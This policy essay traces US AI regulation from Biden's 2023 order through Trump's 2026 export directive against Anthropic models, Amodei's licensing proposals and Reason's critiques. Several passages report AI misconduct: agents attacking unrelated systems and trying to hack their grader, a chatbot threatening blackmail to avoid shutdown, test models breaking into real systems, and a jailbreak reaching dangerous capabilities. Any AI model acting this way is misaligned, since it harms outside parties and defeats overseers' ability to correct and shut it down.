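Liz Wolfe had noted two days after Biden signed the order that a new president can cancel executive orders. She also doubted that the government could enforce it. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, raised the same question. The Defense Production Act gave the government a way to enforce the order's reporting requirements, since anyone who wilfully refuses to supply information under the act risks a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large technology company, but the prison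 term would concern its executives.

### Whether reporting would have grown into approval

Bailey called it "an even bigger worry" that the testing rules would quickly turn into something like the FDA's "deadly slow" approval of drugs. He did not explain how, but Adam Thierer, whom Wolfe quotes, suggested that agencies would gradually convert voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime", and that Congress's failure to legislate would make this easier.

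The order's text gives that theory some support, because three of its provisions could each have been a starting point for a licensing system. The order directed officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, publication or use of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It also directed the Department of Commerce to make regulatory recommendations on models with published weights.

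The Commerce Department's July 2024 report on published model weights advised monitoring the risks and did not call for restrictions. But in January 2025 the department issued a rule on exports of AI chips that also required permission to export the weights of some advanced models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule used a compute threshold, as the 2023 order had. Officials had first used such a threshold to decide who must report, and the rule used one to help decide who needed a licence.

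That is the strongest support in the record for Bailey's fear, but it is weak. The rule relied on export law, covered only models whose weights were not public, and did not stop a company from releasing a model to American customers. It also never took effect in practice. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that Trump's officials announced its withdrawal two days before companies were due to comply.

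Bailey had predicted that drug-style approval would arrive quickly, and it did not. Whether it would have arrived eventually is unknown, because Trump ended the order before Commerce had finished the reporting rule. The opposite prediction, that the order would never lead to more than reporting, is untested for the same reason. Trump's own AI order of June 2026 does not settle the matter, since Biden's had ended well over a year earlier. An approval system would in any case have needed another legal basis, probably a new statute, because the power to demand information does not include the power to forbid a release.

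Defenders of the order thought reporting was worthwhile because officials could act on the information without controlling what a company publishes. If a developer finds that its model can discover software flaws, the government can start repairing its own systems before criminals get a similar model. The Commerce Department also wanted to know whether models were reliable enough for military equipment and whether their owners could stop foreign spies from stealing them. The reports would give Congress more information if it later decided to write a law.

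The weakness of this case is that the government might learn of a serious danger and be able to do little except ask the developer to wait. Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* reports that some experts did not think the order was enough, and they wanted more for that kind of reason. Officials also made Bailey's suspicion more plausible by promising more than disclosure can deliver. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected the reports for Commerce, called the information vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards".

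### Foreign rivals

Bailey argued that foreign developers, free of American rules, would overtake American companies. He overlooked the order's cloud provisions, which covered foreign developers who rented American computers. But he was right that the rules were uneven, since a Chinese company training a model on its own machines in China did not have to report anything.

Chinese models did improve greatly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, and the model came close to the best American reasoning models. But the order is a poor explanation for that success, because an American company could have trained the same model without filing a report. R1 was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each piece of text), trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for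 each piece of text, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the order's general reporting threshold.

The order also had little time to slow companies down, and it required only modest paperwork from the few it covered. Chinese developers had skilled engineers, access to published American research and stocks of American chips regardless of the order's reporting requirements. They also stayed close behind in 2025 and 2026, when the order was no longer in force. The order may have delayed American companies a little, but nobody has shown that it caused them to lose their lead.

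### Watermarks, jobs and immigration

Bailey was right that scammers will ignore watermarks. Anyone running a model with published weights can leave them out, and even a good watermark only helps with content from companies that choose to add one. But he overlooks the other half of the section, which covered authenticating genuine content. If the government reliably signs its real announcements, a forged one stands out because it has no signature, even if the forger doesn't cooperate.

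Bailey recalled a 2014 prediction that robots would take one in three jobs by 2025, and noted that with just over a year to go, unemployment was at its lowest since 1969. It had risen a little by then, from 3.4% earlier in 2023 to 3.8%, but he was right that the prediction was failing. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but the order did not make one. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explains that the order commissioned a report on how AI was affecting the labour market. That seems a sensible and inexpensive response to uncertainty.

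Bailey praised one part of the order, its instruction to make immigration easier for AI experts. Biden directed officials to speed up visa appointments, clarify the routes open to exceptional researchers and start-up founders, and continue revising the H-1B programme for skilled workers. The new H-1B rule took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. Only Congress could raise the annual limit on H-1B visas.

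### What the Reason Foundation asked for

The Reason Foundation's policy staff welcomed the revocation. *Best practices for development of a federal artificial intelligence action plan*, their submission to the new administration, objects mainly that fears about outcomes such as discrimination had produced premature rules. It calls for agencies to explain how existing law applies to AI before writing new rules. Bailey had concentrated on safety testing, which the submission barely discusses.

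In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), which advises the president, asked the public which federal rules were needlessly holding AI back. Sill, Scribner and Rosenbaum (2025) replied for the foundation a month later in *Comments of Reason Foundation*. They asked for a formal review of rules that conflict with innovation, including the effect of state laws where there is no federal rule. They made no request about licensing, testing or reporting for AI models, and by then Biden's reporting requirement was no longer in effect.

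Their two specific examples concern other industries. They wanted faster permits for power plants because AI data centres use so much electricity, and they blamed delays on environmental reviews and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing process. Bailey had cited the same commission in 2023 as a warning about licensing AI, but this complaint was about licensing reactors.

The other example was railway inspection. Federal rules require people to inspect track by eye at fixed intervals, even where sensors on passing trains can do part of the job. In trials under waivers from those rules, defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles of inspected track, and derailments caused by track faults fell from 11 a year to three. The figures come from the railway industry's association, which wants the waivers extended, and the number of derailments is small enough for chance to matter. Sill and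 colleagues wanted to keep the inspectors but move them to switches and other equipment that the sensors can't check, where human inspectors had found most of the other defects.

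## Trump's controls on model releases and Anthropic's proposed rules

After Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, the federal government asked little of AI developers for more than a year. In June 2026, his administration issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models within days of launching them. Reason's writers had long warned that federal control would benefit the largest AI companies, but here the government had acted against one of them.

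### The June order and the export directive

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, notes that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier proposed order. Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly, had partly inspired that proposal.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the new order published in the Federal Register, directs security agencies to build classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may help choose those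 partners. All of this is voluntary, and the section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Some critics wanted the order to go further. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part and that the review could be too short to find the risks.

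Ten days after signing the order, the administration turned to export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as a version of its new Mythos 5 that was safe for general use. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Elizabeth Nolan Brown recounted in Reason that the White House sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June barring foreign nationals in the United States, and everyone abroad, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic employees on work visas, because export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no immediate way to exclude only those users, so it cut off everyone.

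The order's disclaimer did not help Anthropic, because it states only that one section of the order creates no licensing power. Officials keep the powers they already have under other laws, including export law.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Brown cites an Axios report that the White House acted after an urgent warning from Amazon, which said it had jailbroken the model and reached capabilities that threatened national security. If that was accurate, officials had good reason to move fast. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government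 did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

Brown suspected another motive, writing that the move "sure looks like payback". Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk" and forbidding government agencies and contractors to use its technology. That history and the unexplained letter are reasonable grounds for suspicion. But the reported warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, soon had to negotiate over a model too. Officials may have had both motives.

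Adam Thierer told Politico that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". He adds, in the extract in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that the government's plan to vet models was "not voluntary at all".

### OpenAI, the August ruling and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after negotiating with the government. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes an approach that included threats of export controls, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, and Altman called the process "very productive". But any developer that had just seen Anthropic lose its main product would want some informal reassurance from the government before launching.

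The government and the industry had no agreed scale for judging when a jailbreak was serious enough to raise an alarm. One source told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. The government's AI testing centre had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

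Anthropic won a court case that summer, though not over the June directive. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that on 27 August a judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government. The judge found that the rules violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech. According to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), that speech was Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's views on how to use AI. The ruling makes Brown's suspicion more credible, because a court found that the same administration had retaliated against the same company. It does not prove his suspicion about the directive, and officials gave a different reason for issuing it.

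The voluntary framework Trump ordered was due on 1 August, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system", meaning that the government controls releases much as a licensing agency would, although no statute creates a licence. Conner notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

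This is in some ways worse than the agency Altman proposed in 2023, because a start-up that has not seen the framework cannot plan for it. Under a licensing statute, developers would at least know which models needed a licence, and a company refused one could normally appeal to a court.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have power over model releases two days before the letter arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he contrasts how fast AI moves with how slowly political institutions do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted frontier models to be rigorously tested, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and the release of unsafe ones "blocked or reversed". After the directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through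 a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and argued that companies must slow the rate at which models improve. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

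His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements. Tosin Akintola's article in Reason the same day describes several of them in detail:

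- risk assessments whenever a company trains a new frontier model or deploys it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with power to block models that present an "unacceptable risk"
- embedded evaluators, who would work for the government or for private bodies with a government licence
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
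- control of the pace of AI progress across the industry

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His plan also differs, at least in form, from a conventional licence, because a developer could release a model unless an official blocked it. Mandatory testing narrows that difference, since a company could not release a model until the testers had finished.

### Reason's replies

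Reason had been arguing with Amodei since June 2025, when he wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He preferred a federal transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap until Congress acted. Reason replied that 50 sets of transparency rules would be a burden even if each was modest. It quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency, to audits and even criminal penalties. The magazine also quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute against Amodei, though Mittelsteadt thought national transparency rules were "absolutely the way to go". The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium.

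The headline of that article accused Amodei of wanting Washington to keep his competitors off the market. That was exaggerated, because a transparency rule doesn't keep anyone off the market. The accusation fits his 2026 proposals better, because they include a power to stop a release.

The article also played down the danger. Amodei had described a stress test in which a chatbot threatened to expose an affair unless its user dropped plans to shut it down. Mittelsteadt called the test "very contrived" and said that people can simply turn an AI system off. Incidents in 2026 make this less reassuring, because people could turn the models off only after the models had broken into someone else's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had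 told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

Those cases are also a problem for supporters of licensing, because they happened during testing and a rule that applied only to public release would not have prevented them. They more strongly support placing evaluators inside the companies, and Amodei's proposal to cover internal training and deployment.

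Reason said in the headline of Akintola's reply to the September essay that AI executives "could just slow down themselves". But a company that slows down alone gains little time, because it can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it leads by three months and spends an extra six months on safety work, it ends up three months behind, and the world gets the more capable model only three months later than it otherwise would.

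Still, Amodei can't dismiss the suggestion entirely. He believes in a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leader's responsible practices, and if he is right, some of them might copy a slowdown. Akintola reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed with the September essay, so the companies might slow down together. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law, which may be one reason Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support. It would also closely resemble a cartel, which a libertarian magazine should find even worse than a regulator.

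Akintola also doubts that embedded evaluators would be neutral. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where embedded supervisors work for federal bodies such as the Federal Reserve, and Akintola finds it hard to imagine an independent agency in the current political climate. In September this objection applied mainly to the banking analogy, because Amodei was proposing third-party evaluators such as the nonprofit METR. It applies more strongly to the November version, because an administration that disliked a company could send hostile evaluators if they must work for the government or hold its licence.

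Akintola says that METR, a private evaluator, has significant ties to Anthropic, and quotes METR's complaint that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from a November assessment. METR had evidently seen that evidence, so its complaint is about what the public could check. This matters because outside evaluation is supposed to reassure people who don't trust the company.

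Akintola's best point is that Amodei does not define "unacceptable risk". Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, but an agency could hold hearings, publish its reasons and still block almost anything under a standard that vague.

Akintola writes that Amodei has "a short memory", since the administration has already made arbitrary, secret decisions to block models, including Anthropic's. Amodei could fairly answer that this is why he wants a process set out in law. The June letter came with no published standard or detailed evidence, and a good statute would require both.

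### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had already drafted a much narrower power to block model releases. In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* puts the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The bill did not require evaluators to be licensed, so a developer might have been able to pick a lenient one.

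Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were furious about the bill, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was not precise enough. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put existing ideas into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what it contains, and that these terms were bad even for a compromise.

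Amodei conceded some of this in a December post on X, which the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said Anthropic should not have presented the text as though it were a complete bill, and that the text overrode state law too broadly. He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

The draft bill does not fit easily with Reason's account of regulatory capture, because an incumbent wrote weak rules for itself. A start-up would have had little to fear from a power that applied only to imminent disasters. The bill better fits another kind of capture, in which companies write rules that require little of them. Neely worries about this, noting that a regulated company tends to set standards it can meet.

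### Two fears about official discretion

Reason's writers fear both that the largest companies will control their regulator and that politicians will use regulation to control those companies. These fears are compatible because, if officials can stop a release without meeting a fixed standard, the outcome depends on who has influence with them. A company on good terms with the White House can use that power against its rivals, but it could lose its own product if it falls out of favor after the next election.

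The two fears are harder to combine into an explanation of what Anthropic wants. Akintola calls Amodei's framework "anticompetitive" and, in the same paragraph, describes the government's attempt to strong-arm Anthropic. A company that expects officials to mistreat it seems unlikely to gain from giving them more power. Anthropic might be betting on a friendlier administration, or Amodei may believe what he says about the danger. The company might also prefer predictable rules to unexpected government letters, since predictability would be valuable to a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

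Some people who favour regulation share Reason's distrust of Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Like Sanders, Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

The usual way to protect a regulator from the president is to make it more independent, but an independent agency that relies on the industry for expertise may end up closer to the companies. Narrow standards enforced by a court help with both problems, because neither a lobbyist nor a president can easily change them. Safety advocates partly agree. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to restrict or pause dangerous models.

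Narrow standards may fail when they matter most. Under Anthropic's draft, officials who strongly suspected that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might have been unable to prove that the danger was imminent. A looser standard would let them act sooner, but also let them act against a company they disliked. Anyone who fears catastrophe more than political abuse will be willing to give officials more discretion than Reason is.

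But defeating a licensing bill does not remove that discretion. Officials controlled Anthropic's release in June without any licensing law, and export law exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on public notice and judicial review. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to narrow the export powers. None of Amodei's five principles, as he summarises them, would narrow those powers, so a president could still use export law against a model that had passed every test.
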